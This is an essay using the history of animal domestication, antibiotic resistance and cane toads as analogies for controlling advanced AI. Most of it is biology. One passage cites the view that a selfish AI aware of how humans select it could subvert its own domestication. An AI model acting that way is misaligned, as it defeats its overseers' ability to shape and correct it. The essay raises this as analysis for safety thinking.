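# Human control over animals, pathogens and invasive species as a guide to advanced AI

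## What does it mean to control a living thing that pursues its own ends?

Humans have managed other living things for thousands of years. They have bred animals for food and work, moved species between continents, released natural enemies of pests, and tried to suppress or eradicate the microbes that cause disease. These organisms eat, hide, fight and multiply for their own ends, and humans have had mixed success in controlling them. People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history because some of them expect engineers to build AI systems that pursue their own objectives, and nobody has long experience of controlling such systems.

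A sheepdog is one of the successes. It stalks and chases livestock because it inherited those behaviors from wolves, and breeders kept them while selecting against the kill. A shepherd can start, turn and stop the dog with a whistle from across a valley.

In 1935, scientists in Queensland, Australia, released cane toads, a large poisonous species from Central and South America, to eat the beetles whose larvae damage sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but their descendants have spread across much of northern Australia, where they poison the native predators that try to eat them.

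Bacteria can become harder to control within a single patient. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic that kills nearly every cell, but a few that happen to carry a protective gene survive and multiply into the space the others left. The next course of the same drug does much less, so the doctor has lost some control over the infection even though the bacteria planned nothing.

Whether an AI system with objectives would be like the dog, the toad, the bacterium or none of them depends partly on what it means for each to have ends. All three organisms are goal-directed agents in the loose sense that the ends they pursue help explain what they do, but a dog also wants things, which a bacterium almost certainly does not.

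### Desires and as-if goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will behave as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. When both are impractical, one can take the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People who design traps for mammals reason this way, and so does anyone playing against a chess computer. Dennett also applies the method to clams, thermostats and apple trees, describing some apple varieties as more "cautious" than others about concluding that spring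 has come.

The intentional stance therefore works on both the sheepdog and the bacterium, which is a reason to use it with care. Dennett would resist a sharp line between a dog's real desires and a microbe's pretend ones. He holds that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that we need not find anything further inside the system. Even if he is right, we can still distinguish systems by what would have to change for their goals to change, and that distinction matters for control.

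A dog's ends come from states of its nervous system, such as hunger, fear, the urge to chase and attachment to a handler, and these change with experience. A bacterial lineage that has become resistant to an antibiotic may have no such states. The surviving cells already carried the resistance gene and the others died, so the survivors need not have detected the drug or worked out a response. An observer who looks at the population a week later can still say that it "found a way round" the antibiotic. That description gives the bacteria an as-if goal, which is an end that people attribute to a gene, microbe or lineage because selection makes it behave as though it sought to reproduce.

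Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, calls this way of talking agential thinking. According to Wilson's review of his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha recognises three kinds of biological fact that can justify it: goal-directed behaviour, behaviour that adjusts flexibly to circumstances, and adaptations, meaning traits that evolved because they gave an advantage. An animal has all three, but a gene has only adaptations, so there is much less support for talking about what a gene "wants". In his view, agential thinking is often sound when applied to the products of selection, such as a cactus that grows spines "in order to" deter browsing animals. It often leads to confusion when applied to selection itself, such as saying that evolution is "trying" to beat a drug.

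Okasha adds the condition that an agent's traits should have evolved because they contribute to a single overall end, which he calls unity of purpose. Organisms mostly meet this condition. One exception is that mitochondrial genes make some flowering plants male-sterile, which helps those genes reach the next generation but is not a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree, that human agents also tolerate plenty of inner conflict, and that biologists don't have to switch from the organism to the gene to describe such cases. His example is the red fire ant, whose workers kill queens with a certain genotype. A biologist can describe this as a gene eliminating its rival or as something ants do. Wilson seems right that biologists have more freedom to choose between descriptions than Okasha suggests. But the choice matters to someone who wants to stop the killing, because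 the first description suggests changing which ants breed and the second suggests changing how the ants behave.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, objects to the whole vocabulary and has accused biologists who use it of "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* recounts that Dennett found neither good examples nor a sustained argument for this charge. Other biologists and philosophers go further than Okasha in the opposite direction and claim that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. *Biological agency* calls that idea theoretically unsound. Whether it is right makes no difference to control, since a breeder can work on a dog's desires whatever their ultimate explanation.

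A breeder or trainer can work on an animal's desire. Rewards can redirect it, habituation can dull it, and choosing the calmer puppies over several generations can weaken it in the whole line. An as-if goal gives them nothing similar to work on, because it is only a summary of what selection favours. Nobody can teach a bacterial lineage to care less about reproducing. If a variant appeared that reproduced less, the others would outnumber it, and the lineage would appear to pursue reproduction as strongly as before. The only way to change the goal is to change which variants leave descendants.

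The summary can also make a lineage seem more capable than it is. Okasha finds no theoretical guarantee that natural selection maximises fitness, so a lineage may fail at its as-if goal and die out. An animal with desires can quickly try something else when one approach fails, but a lineage has no fallback plan and can use only the variants that happen to arise.

Most animals have both kinds of end. Each cane toad wants food and a mate, and over generations the population also changes in whatever direction leaves more toads. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that a chess program has a goal only in a thin sense. Its "goal" of winning is conditional and short-sighted, and the program has no conception of what it is or how it came to be. They expect developers to have strong commercial reasons to build systems that do have such a conception,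 which would be closer to agents in the human sense. Whether today's AI systems have goals of that kind is disputed.

### How selection works, and who does the selecting

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
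3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

A population will generally evolve while all three conditions hold. The conditions require some form of inheritance, but it need not be genetic. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, selection will still favor the one that divides faster. Philosophers have since found exceptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects. A population can meet the conditions without evolving if selection keeps several types in balance. It can also evolve when two types leave the same average number of offspring but one produces them in half the time. The conditions are still a good approximation, but the second exception shows that the speed of reproduction matters as well as the number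 of offspring.

Lewontin describes an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues that shows how little the process needs. They put RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, in a test tube with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors produced mutants, and one of them resisted a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. Without the chemical, both the ordinary RNA and the mutant doubled every 1.0 minutes. With it, the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. If growth continues unhindered at those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary molecules grows after *t* minutes by a factor of

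2^(*t*/2.0 − *t*/4.1)

which comes to about 1,450 after 41 minutes. A mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would by then be the majority. The chemical slowed both types, and it was also the only reason the mutant had any advantage.

Lewontin's conditions don't specify what makes some types reproduce more than others. In natural selection, the causes include drought, predators, disease, rivals and mates. In artificial selection, humans decide which individuals breed. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, and he described an intermediate case he called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without intending to, by keeping their best animals and losing or killing the rest.

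Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection and breeding meet the same three conditions but produce different kinds of creature, depending on who or what does the selecting. In the wild, selection generally rewards traits that secure survival and resources. Breeders have often killed or refused to breed dogs that threatened people, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. People have also bred dogs to fight, so the results can reflect a breeder's bad wishes as well as good ones. Boudry and Friederich suggest that talk of selfish genes is useful mainly where no person is choosing which animals breed. One can insist, they remark, that the genes of cocker spaniels are manipulating humans by making floppy-eared animals that humans find irresistible. That description is not strictly false, but it explains very little, because a person with preferences was already doing the choosing.

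### Four grades of control

"Control" covers at least four achievements, and people have often managed one without the others.

The first is directing behaviour, which means getting an individual to do something or refrain from it. It works through whatever the animal can learn, fear or enjoy. Taming is an example. It accustoms one animal to people, but its young don't inherit the effect, so each generation has to be tamed again.

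Controlling reproduction is slower, and its effects accumulate. Domestication is heritable change in a population living under human management. Definitions differ, but Boudry and Friederich report that control of breeding is the most common test. The house cat is at best half domesticated by that test, since the great majority of cats choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich apply the test to AI by treating decisions about which systems to develop, approve and release as the counterpart of breeding. They also warn that passing the test does not make something safe. For example, a guard dog bred for ferocity would pass easily.

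Containing an organism's spread requires less control than managing its behaviour or breeding. A fence, a quarantine or a stretch of sea only has to keep the organism from crossing. But a single failure may be enough to let it spread if whatever gets out can reproduce.

Eradication is the permanent removal of every individual from a defined area or, as with smallpox, from the world. It does not require influencing what the target wants or does, but it does require finding the last survivors. A campaign that kills 99 per cent and then runs out of money may leave a population that recovers within a few years.

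These kinds of control can't be ranked from weak to strong, because a person can have one without another. A dairy farmer can decide every mating a bull ever has, yet the bull may still attack him if he turns his back. A falconer can have a wild-caught hawk that comes when he calls, even though he had no say in its ancestry.

### Five questions for comparing the cases

Five questions help explain why control succeeded or failed in each case. Outcomes alone are a poor basis for comparison, since two failures may have quite different causes.

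1. *Who decides what reproduces?* The breeder decides for the sheepdog. The toads decide for themselves, and under an antibiotic the survivors are whichever cells the drug fails to kill. The answer can also change: an animal line that escapes and breeds outside human control has gone feral, and natural selection takes over again.

2. *Does the target adapt faster than the controller responds?* Some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes or so in good conditions, while a new antibiotic takes years to develop. A dog breeder who dislikes a litter can act before the next one. The relevant speed on the human side includes noticing the problem and agreeing to do something about it, which may take longer than the remedy.

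3. *Can a release be undone?* If it can, people may learn by trial and error. If it cannot, as with the toads across most of their Australian range, the first serious error may be permanent.

4. *Does the control measure itself favour variants that escape it?* In Spiegelman's test tube it did. Refusing to breed from aggressive dogs has the reverse effect, because the measure favours the very trait that the breeder wants. A measure may also do some of each, for instance when it removes only the offenders that someone catches.

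5. *Which party understands the other?* Humans have held the advantage in every historical case, though the people who released the cane toad understood it badly and bacteria have become resistant while understanding nothing. An AI system might reverse the advantage. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent that knew how humans were selecting it could be expected to subvert its own domestication.

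### Reference classes and priors

These comparisons rely on a reference class, which is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs within that class. A prior is the probability a person assigns to an outcome before weighing the evidence specific to the new case, and people often use the base rate as their prior.

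Suppose, for example, that 20 out of 100 past releases of a kind of animal ended badly. A person who knows nothing else about the next release might give it a 20 per cent chance of ending badly, or odds of 1 to 4. A field trial then finds a warning sign that is twice as common before bad releases as before good ones. The odds double to 1 to 2, and the probability rises to about 33 per cent. The same warning sign would raise a prior of 2 per cent to only about 4 per cent.

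People can estimate the risk of an established technology from its own record, just as an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. A technology without precedent has no such record, so people must argue from how it works, trust intuition, or use the record of other things they consider similar. They turn to other records because a count of real events can check an argument that merely sounds convincing. But it is hard to choose the right comparison. Someone who compares advanced AI to sheepdogs will start from a much lower probability of disaster than someone who compares it to cane toads, though both comparisons rest on real cases.

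## How did humans domesticate animals, and why did most species stay wild?

The sheepdog is a single success, so it cannot show how often humans succeed at domestication. Estimating the success rate requires counting the animals that people might have domesticated but did not. It also requires considering what people were doing at the time, because in several cases they were probably not trying to domesticate anything.

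### Three pathways

In 2012 the archaeologist Melinda Zeder proposed that animals had entered domestication by three pathways, which differ in how the relationship with humans began.

On the commensal pathway, animals come to people for food. Camps and villages produce scraps, and stored grain attracts mice. Wild animals that tolerate people come in to eat both. The less fearful ones eat more and raise more young there, so the local population becomes less fearful over many generations without anyone choosing which animals breed. People may later find the animals useful and, later still, begin to make that choice. Dogs and cats are the usual examples, though some researchers think that dogs began with hunters who raised wolf pups. Chickens seem to have been domesticated in a similar way. According to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025),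 dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet.

The prey pathway began with hunting. When game grew scarce, hunters could keep a herd going by killing young males and sparing females, since a few males can father all the young. Later they guarded the herd, penned it and finally chose which males bred. Zeder and Brian Hesse found evidence of the early part of this sequence in goat bones from Ganj Dareh in western Iran. About 10,000 years ago, people there killed most males young and kept females into adulthood. The goats were still as large as wild ones, so people were managing herds before the animals visibly changed.

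On the directed pathway, people who already kept livestock caught a wild species for a particular purpose, such as transport, and controlled its breeding from early on. Zeder placed the donkey, the camel and the horse on this pathway. More recent ancient DNA research suggests that people domesticated horses at least twice, the first time for meat.

### Dating the dog and the horse

Dogs are the only animals that people domesticated before they began farming. Until recently, the oldest undisputed dog DNA was about 10,900 years old. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (2026) reports genomes from a 15,800-year-old dog at Pınarbaşı in Turkey and a 14,300-year-old dog at Gough's Cave in England. Both belonged to a genetically uniform population that lived across Europe and Anatolia, which suggests that different groups of hunter-gatherers exchanged dogs.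 A 14,200-year-old dog from Switzerland, described in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (2026), was closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones. Dogs must therefore have begun to diversify well before then, but these genomes do not show when.

There is much more evidence for horses. Librado, Tressières and colleagues analysed 475 ancient horse genomes for signs that people controlled breeding (*Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, 2024). One sign is mating between close relatives, which wild horses avoid. Another is a short generation time, which results when breeders use younger animals. DNA can reveal generation time because mutations and the reshuffling of parental DNA in eggs and sperm accumulate with each generation. If two horses lived at the same time, the one separated from their common ancestor by more generations had forebears that bred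 younger.

Horse generations averaged about 7.4 years over the past 15,000 years. Around 3500 BCE they became much shorter at Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan whose people lived almost entirely on horses. The herds there had been shrinking for about 20 generations, and Librado and colleagues suggest that people began to manage breeding to protect their supply of meat, which fits the prey pathway. The researchers found no close-kin mating at Botai, and its horses were not the ancestors of modern domestic ones.

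Those ancestors lived further west, on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas. From about 2700 BCE, their breeding population shrank to the equivalent of roughly 500 animals. Around 2200 BCE, close relatives began to mate and the generation time fell to about 3.5 years. The population then grew nearly fourteenfold within 30 generations, and its descendants eventually replaced almost every local horse lineage in Eurasia.

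In *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) dispute the claim that domestication began then. They argue that people milked, managed and rode several horse populations a thousand years or more earlier. At Botai, five of 19 measurable horse teeth have wear similar to what a rope bit produced in their riding experiment. Two people of the Yamnaya culture, steppe herders of about 3200 to 2600 BCE, had traces of horse milk in their dental plaque. Some Yamnaya skeletons have changes that the three authors associate with habitual riding. Yamnaya horses supplied about 95 per cent of the ancestry of the horses that spread after 2200 BCE.

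None of this evidence shows controlled breeding on the later scale, and Librado and colleagues allow that some people may have ridden earlier. So part of the dispute is whether domestication begins with using and managing animals or with controlling their reproduction. The two groups also disagree about whether steppe migrants took horses into Europe around 3000 BCE. Librado and colleagues argue against it, partly because horses from the Corded Ware culture, which arose in central Europe at about that time, had no detectable steppe ancestry. But all four of those horses came from one unusual ritual site in Germany, as Anthony and colleagues point out, so they are weak evidence about the culture's horses as a whole.

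### Fourteen species out of 148

Jared Diamond gave the best-known success rate for domestication in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). He counted 148 candidate species, which were wild land mammals that eat plants, or both plants and meat, and weigh more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) on average. People had domesticated 14 of them, or about 9.5 per cent. These were 13 of the 72 candidates in Eurasia (including North Africa) and one of the 24 in the Americas. People had domesticated none of the 51 candidates in sub-Saharan Africa, nor the only one in Australia.

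Diamond thought the animals themselves explained most of the failures. He listed six traits, any one of which could block domestication:

- a diet that people cannot easily supply
- slow growth
- reluctance to breed in captivity
- a dangerous temper
- a tendency to panic in enclosures
- a social life without a herd hierarchy in which humans can take the leader's place.

The success rate can be low even if none of these obstacles is very common. Suppose each of the six ruled out one species in three, independently of the others. The share of species that avoided all six would be (2/3)^6, or about 9 per cent, which is close to Diamond's figure.

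The count is an imperfect measure of how often attempts at domestication succeeded. The weight limit leaves out dogs, cats, rabbits and chickens. More seriously, the denominator is the number of species that existed, and nobody knows how many of them people tried to domesticate. People who already kept cattle had little reason to start again with buffalo. Diamond also drew up his list knowing which species had stayed wild, and disqualifying traits are easy to find in hindsight. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was large and dangerous. If it had stayed wild, its temper would seem enough to explain why.

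Luck is hard to accept as the reason that none of sub-Saharan Africa's 51 candidate species was domesticated. If each had the same chance as a Eurasian species, 13 in 72, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of no successes would be (59/72)^51, or about 1 in 26,000. The outcomes were surely not independent, but something probably differed between the continents. Diamond thought it was the animals. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, call that explanation nonsensical because Africa had wild relatives of most of the species domesticated in Eurasia. They add that most domestic animals evolved in Asia, so Europe "failed" too. Diamond could reply that close relatives may differ in the traits that matter. His favourite example was the zebra, a relative of the horse.

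### Zebras and elephants

Zebras fail Diamond's test mainly because of their temper. They bite and hold on, and become more dangerous with age. People have nevertheless trained individual zebras to pull carriages, which leaves open whether a line of zebras could become calmer over generations.

Lord and colleagues argue that nobody has tested whether zebras can be domesticated. In the largest deliberate attempt, most of the animals died within a year without breeding. They conclude that zebras are harder than horses to keep in captivity. That doesn't make zebras impossible to domesticate, since domestication takes many generations. The horse's history offers some support for this view. Anthony and colleagues report work by Liu and others on a gene linked to fear and anxiety, which may have made horses calmer around people. Selection on it began around 3000 BCE, according to their model. If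 that is right, modern horses are calm partly because they were domesticated, and comparing them with wild zebras is unfair.

The zebra's difficulties in captivity still matter, because people cannot select among animals that die before breeding. Lord and colleagues themselves find that species' starting points differ a good deal. Nearly all the major laboratory animals came from populations that already lived around humans. Researchers caught the first laboratory fruit flies with fruit left on window sills, and one common strain of rat descends from animals trapped at a meat company's dump. By contrast, the most successful attempt to establish an octopus as a laboratory animal lasted three generations, and 85 per cent of the octopuses died because of escapes, poor diet and poor water. Diamond was probably right that some species are much harder to start domesticating than others, but the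 evidence that any species is permanently impossible to domesticate is weaker.

Elephants are docile enough to have hauled timber and carried soldiers for thousands of years, but they grow too slowly to be good candidates for domestication. A pregnancy lasts about 22 months and a calf takes more than a decade to mature, so people who wanted a working elephant have mostly found it cheaper to catch a wild one and tame it. Horse breeders of 2200 BCE could breed about six generations in the 20 years or more that one elephant generation takes.

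Keepers of working elephants therefore direct the behaviour of very large animals without controlling the ancestry of most of them. Some researchers call these elephants "semi-domestic". *Evolving around humans*, by Lord, Larson and colleagues, lists that term as one of 13 coined in the literature on domestication, with 38 definitions among them.

### Did domestication take millennia?

Many archaeologists now think that early domestication was slow and largely unplanned. Spengler and colleagues describe a shift towards this view since about 2009. They consider the case strong for early cereals but say its supporters have not shown it for every crop, and animals vary at least as much.

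Modelling suggests that selection on the fear gene began in the ancestors of modern horses about 800 years before the tightly controlled breeding of 2200 BCE, or roughly 110 generations at 7.4 years each. At the later pace of 3.5 years per generation, the same number would have taken less than 400 years. The final stage was faster still, but it involved moving and breeding horses that people had already domesticated rather than changing wild ones. In the Carpathian Basin, in and around present-day Hungary, the last horse with typical local ancestry dates from about 2033 BCE and the first of the new type from about 1822 BCE.

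Aquatic farming is a better test of how fast people can domesticate wild animals. Carlos Duarte and colleagues estimated in *Rapid Domestication of Marine Species* (2007) that people had domesticated about 430 aquatic species since the start of the twentieth century, or 97 per cent of those then farmed, including 106 in the decade before the paper. Most of these efforts were deliberate from the outset. A single female fish or oyster can also produce thousands or millions of eggs, so a farmer can raise a large population from a few parents.

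Some of the 430 species are probably not domesticated, because a farm can raise a species without changing it genetically, or even without breeding it. Eel farmers, for instance, still depend on young eels caught in the wild. Duarte's count shows that people can bring many species into captivity within a century, but not that heritable change came equally fast, although a Soviet experiment with foxes produced tame animals within a few decades. The long timescale seems to apply when nobody controls breeding. Breeders with a goal can go much faster if the species reproduces in captivity.

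### What counts as a domesticated animal?

Control of breeding became the defining test of domestication in the nineteenth century, when learned societies were trying to acclimatise useful species (*The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, 2026). *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) defines it more broadly as one species controlling the fitness of another to obtain resources or services from it. The domesticator need not be human, so insects that cultivate other organisms also count.

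Lord and colleagues want to remove human control from the definition of domestication. They point out that 76 to 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, yet almost everyone calls dogs domestic. They define domestication as evolution in response to an "anthropogenic niche", an environment that human activity creates, and they count a population as domestic once it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. House cats in their original Eurasian range meet this condition, but horses can maintain themselves in the wild, so Lord and colleagues classify horses as animals that exploit human environments without needing them.

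Biologists can apply this definition to living populations without reconstructing an extinct ancestor, but it gives some strange results. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, notes that it counts bed bugs as domestic but not racehorses. It also lets a population become domestic without evolving, if people destroy its natural habitat and it survives only in nest boxes. Kohl would keep the older link to usefulness and define a population as undergoing domestication if it supplies something to humans and evolves to supply more of it.

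In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler and colleagues instead define domestication broadly, as heritable change in a population's traits that results from interactions with humans. They identify nine conditions that researchers have put into definitions, including ownership, intention, control and benefit to humans, and keep only the requirements that the change be heritable and that it occur across a population. *Unravelling domestication* (2025), the introduction to the journal issue in which their paper appeared, acknowledges that this definition covers rats, body lice and birds at garden feeders. The definition would also cover deer that evolved smaller antlers because hunters shot the largest males.

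In 2026 the dispute reached *Philosophical Transactions B*, the journal that had published this second definition. Kosovsky and colleagues argued there that domestication matters too much to be treated mainly as a question of definition. In *Invited reply*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) answered them briefly but mostly addressed Lord and colleagues, whose paper had appeared elsewhere. They object that ecologists already have terms for relationships that one species can or cannot live without. They also argue that if a cat population is domestic when it cannot survive away from people, then conserving coyotes domesticates cats. Spengler used to see cats deep in the forests of upstate New York, but they are now rare there because coyotes have returned.

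That is a good objection to treating dependence as proof of evolution. Their complaint about parasites is less careful. They say Lord and colleagues include bed bugs and reject body lice, when Lord and colleagues include both and reject head lice, which live directly on the human body. Lord has also answered the charge of duplicating an existing ecological term. She told National Geographic that domestication is fundamentally the process by which a population comes to need a human environment, so the overlap is intended.

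The four definitions give quite different lists. Some of the entries below are the authors' own, and others follow from applying their definitions.

| Population | Purugganan: control of fitness | Lord and colleagues: dependence on human environments | Spengler and colleagues: heritable change from human contact | Kohl: evolution towards human use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racehorses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
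| House cats in Europe | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Broiler chickens | Yes | Cannot be assessed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Body lice | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The two widest definitions are misleading about control, because rats and lice have adapted to humans very successfully, yet people have spent centuries trying to get rid of them. Dependence does not guarantee control either, since an animal that can live only in houses may still be unwanted. Purugganan's definition comes closest to what people would want from control, although a fierce guard dog would also meet it.

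### How much of it did people intend?

Darwin's unconscious selection requires only that people keep their best animals, and the commensal pathway does not require even that. Larson and Fuller (2014) used Zeder's three pathways to model how animals could be domesticated without deliberate selection. A trait's usefulness to people is poor evidence that they planned it. Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of ancient cereals which suggests that large grains evolved because seedlings competed in cultivated ground, not because farmers selected for yield.

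An article from the Penn Museum argues that domestication was more deliberate. It says people tamed young animals and kept them into adulthood, which let them limit the available mates and gradually breed out the urge to flee or fight. This is plausible for some species, but it assumes that people controlled mating early, and there is little sign of that in chickens or cats. Horses provide the clearest evidence of intention. By 2200 BCE, breeders were mating close relatives and breeding from younger animals as demand for horses grew, which is hard to explain unless they meant to produce more horses of a particular kind.

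The goat herders of Ganj Dareh fall somewhere in between. They surely meant to keep females alive, but they had no reason to foresee a domestic goat. Early herders could choose what to do with each animal without intending to change the species. Some of Diamond's 14 domesticated species began that way, without any plan to domesticate them, and nobody knows how many of the other 134 anyone seriously tried to domesticate. His 14 out of 148 therefore doesn't measure how often people succeeded when they tried.

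## How deep does breeding for tameness go, and does it last?

Archaeologists can only infer how early breeders chose their animals. A Soviet experiment on foxes gives a much clearer record of what strict selection can do, because the researchers chose the parents of each generation and tested the young.

### The Siberian foxes

The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev noticed that many domestic animals share features such as floppy ears, piebald coats and long breeding seasons. He suspected these were by-products of selection for tameness. In 1959 he began to test the idea in Novosibirsk on silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox. Lyudmila Trut soon became the lead researcher and continued the work after he died in 1985.

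Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes how Belyaev started with 130 foxes, of which 100 were female. Most came from an Estonian fur farm. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. The researchers put each fox in one of three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit when handled, Class II foxes tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

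The researchers chose which foxes to breed by tameness alone. In the years before Trut wrote, typically no more than 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females became parents. Training could not explain the foxes' friendliness, because they received none and most lived in cages with only brief human contact. The researchers also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

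Elite foxes made up 2 per cent of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that 18 per cent of pups were elite in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth. By the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations, the share was 70 to 80 per cent.

The foxes' bodies changed along with their behaviour. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids (stress hormones) were slightly more than half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. The selected pups began to fear unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, instead of the usual six, which gave them longer to bond with people.

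In 1970 the researchers began a second line at the same farm, breeding for aggression. Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, explain that fur farms usually get rid of very aggressive foxes, so the behaviour might otherwise have disappeared from farmed stock. The researchers chose parents by how far away a person was when the caged fox became hostile and how fiercely it responded. By 2015 the line had about 150 breeding animals, compared with about 300 in the tame line, whose foxes sought people out. The aggressive foxes attacked people and were still hard to handle after more than 40 generations.

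### What the founders had already gone through

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. This contradicts popular accounts, which often say that he tamed wild foxes, and Dugatkin (2018), who describes the founders in *The silver fox domestication experiment* as "what amounted to a population of wild foxes".

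The first people who tried to breed captive foxes there had little success because most foxes would not mate and females often ate their young. In the 1880s two farmers succeeded by giving the animals large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. Their successors bred mainly for fur, but breeders of the time associated docility with fertility, and photographs from the 1920s show keepers feeding foxes by hand and holding them. In 1928 a promoter of the trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Genetic evidence supports this history. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024), including Trut, found 15 maternal lineages among 369 farm foxes from North America and Eurasia, all native to North America.

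Trut had already written in 1999 that the founders were farm foxes and tamer than wild ones, so the criticism applies more to the popular story than to her paper. It still matters for estimating how quickly people can tame a wild species, because the foxes that developed dog-like behaviour in ten generations had ancestors that had lived on farms for about 70 years.

Belyaev's group also tried truly wild animals and found them much harder to work with. Trut reports that only eight of the 50 river otters the group caught contributed to the next generation. According to Lord and colleagues, the researchers gave up on the otters because so few bred. Grey rats that already lived near people were easier, and their behaviour changed significantly within 13 generations.

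### The breeder's equation

A simple formula explains why strict selection can work within decades:

R = h²S

- *S*, the selection differential, is the average score of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population they came from.
- *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. It runs from 0 to 1. The square is only a convention, so nobody has to square anything.
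- *R*, the response, is how far the offspring's average moves from the average of their parents' whole generation.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that foxes score 20 on average on a tameness scale, with a standard deviation of 10 and a bell-shaped spread. The tamest 5 per cent of males would average about 40.6 and the tamest 20 per cent of females about 34. The parents' average is then 37.3, so *S* is 17.3. If *h²* is 0.35, close to what Trut's group found for defensive behaviour, then

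R = 0.35 × 17.3 ≈ 6.1

and the next generation averages about 26. Ten rounds at that rate would raise the average to about 81, far above almost any animal in the founding population. Foxes breed once a year, so this would take about a decade.

If a keeper breeds from all but the worst tenth of the animals, *S* is about 2. The average then rises by only 0.7 points a generation, and the same change takes nearly 90 generations. This is one reason early domestication could take so long. The length of a generation matters just as much, and ten generations of elephants would take two centuries.

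The formula predicts the next generation much better than the tenth, because it treats heritability and the spread of scores as fixed, and both can change. Between the tenth and twentieth generations, the share of elite foxes rose from 18 to 35 per cent. If tameness follows a bell curve of constant width, that is a shift of about half a standard deviation, while ten generations at the rate in the example would give a shift of about six standard deviations. Selection uses up some of the variation it depends on, and Trut's group also crossed their foxes with animals from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, which would have brought back some less tame ancestry.

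Selection also cannot favour a tendency that no animal in the population has. Johnson and colleagues take the fast response to selection in the first ten generations as strong evidence that the founders already carried the relevant genetic differences. The Canadian farms probably helped by producing a population that bred in captivity and contained some friendly animals.

### What else changes

Breeders who select animals for one trait get others as well. A single gene may affect several traits (pleiotropy), and genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together (linkage). In a small population, an unrelated trait can also become common by chance.

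In the foxes, unusual features began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations, first white patches, then floppy ears and rolled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and misaligned jaws. The selected foxes matured about a month earlier and had a longer mating season, although no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood. Belyaev's explanation was that genes controlling hormones and the nervous system influence both temperament and the timing of growth, so selecting for one alters the other. Dugatkin favours a later version of this idea, in which selection for tameness reduces the number of neural crest cells. These cells migrate through the embryo and help form pigment, cartilage and glands.

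Lord and colleagues doubt that there is a "domestication syndrome". They set three criteria for a trait to count as part of one: it must appear or increase when selection for tameness begins, be much more common in selected animals, and be more likely in the tamer individuals among them. They found no species in which a trait from the fox experiment met all three. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. But Prince Edward Island farmers had already bred foxes for white markings, and nobody had shown that foxes with curled tails were tamer than the others. Floppy ears, which feature in many retellings, were about equally rare in both groups, with ears staying down unusually long in 0.23 per cent of selected pups and 0.17 per cent of unselected ones.

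Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, replied that these criteria are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. They defend a small core of traits but agree that there is little evidence that pleiotropy causes them. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that researchers had often compared domestic animals with the wrong wild relatives. One study of brain size, for example, compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. They accept only tameness as common to domestic animals, and tameness is part of how people decide that an animal is domestic.

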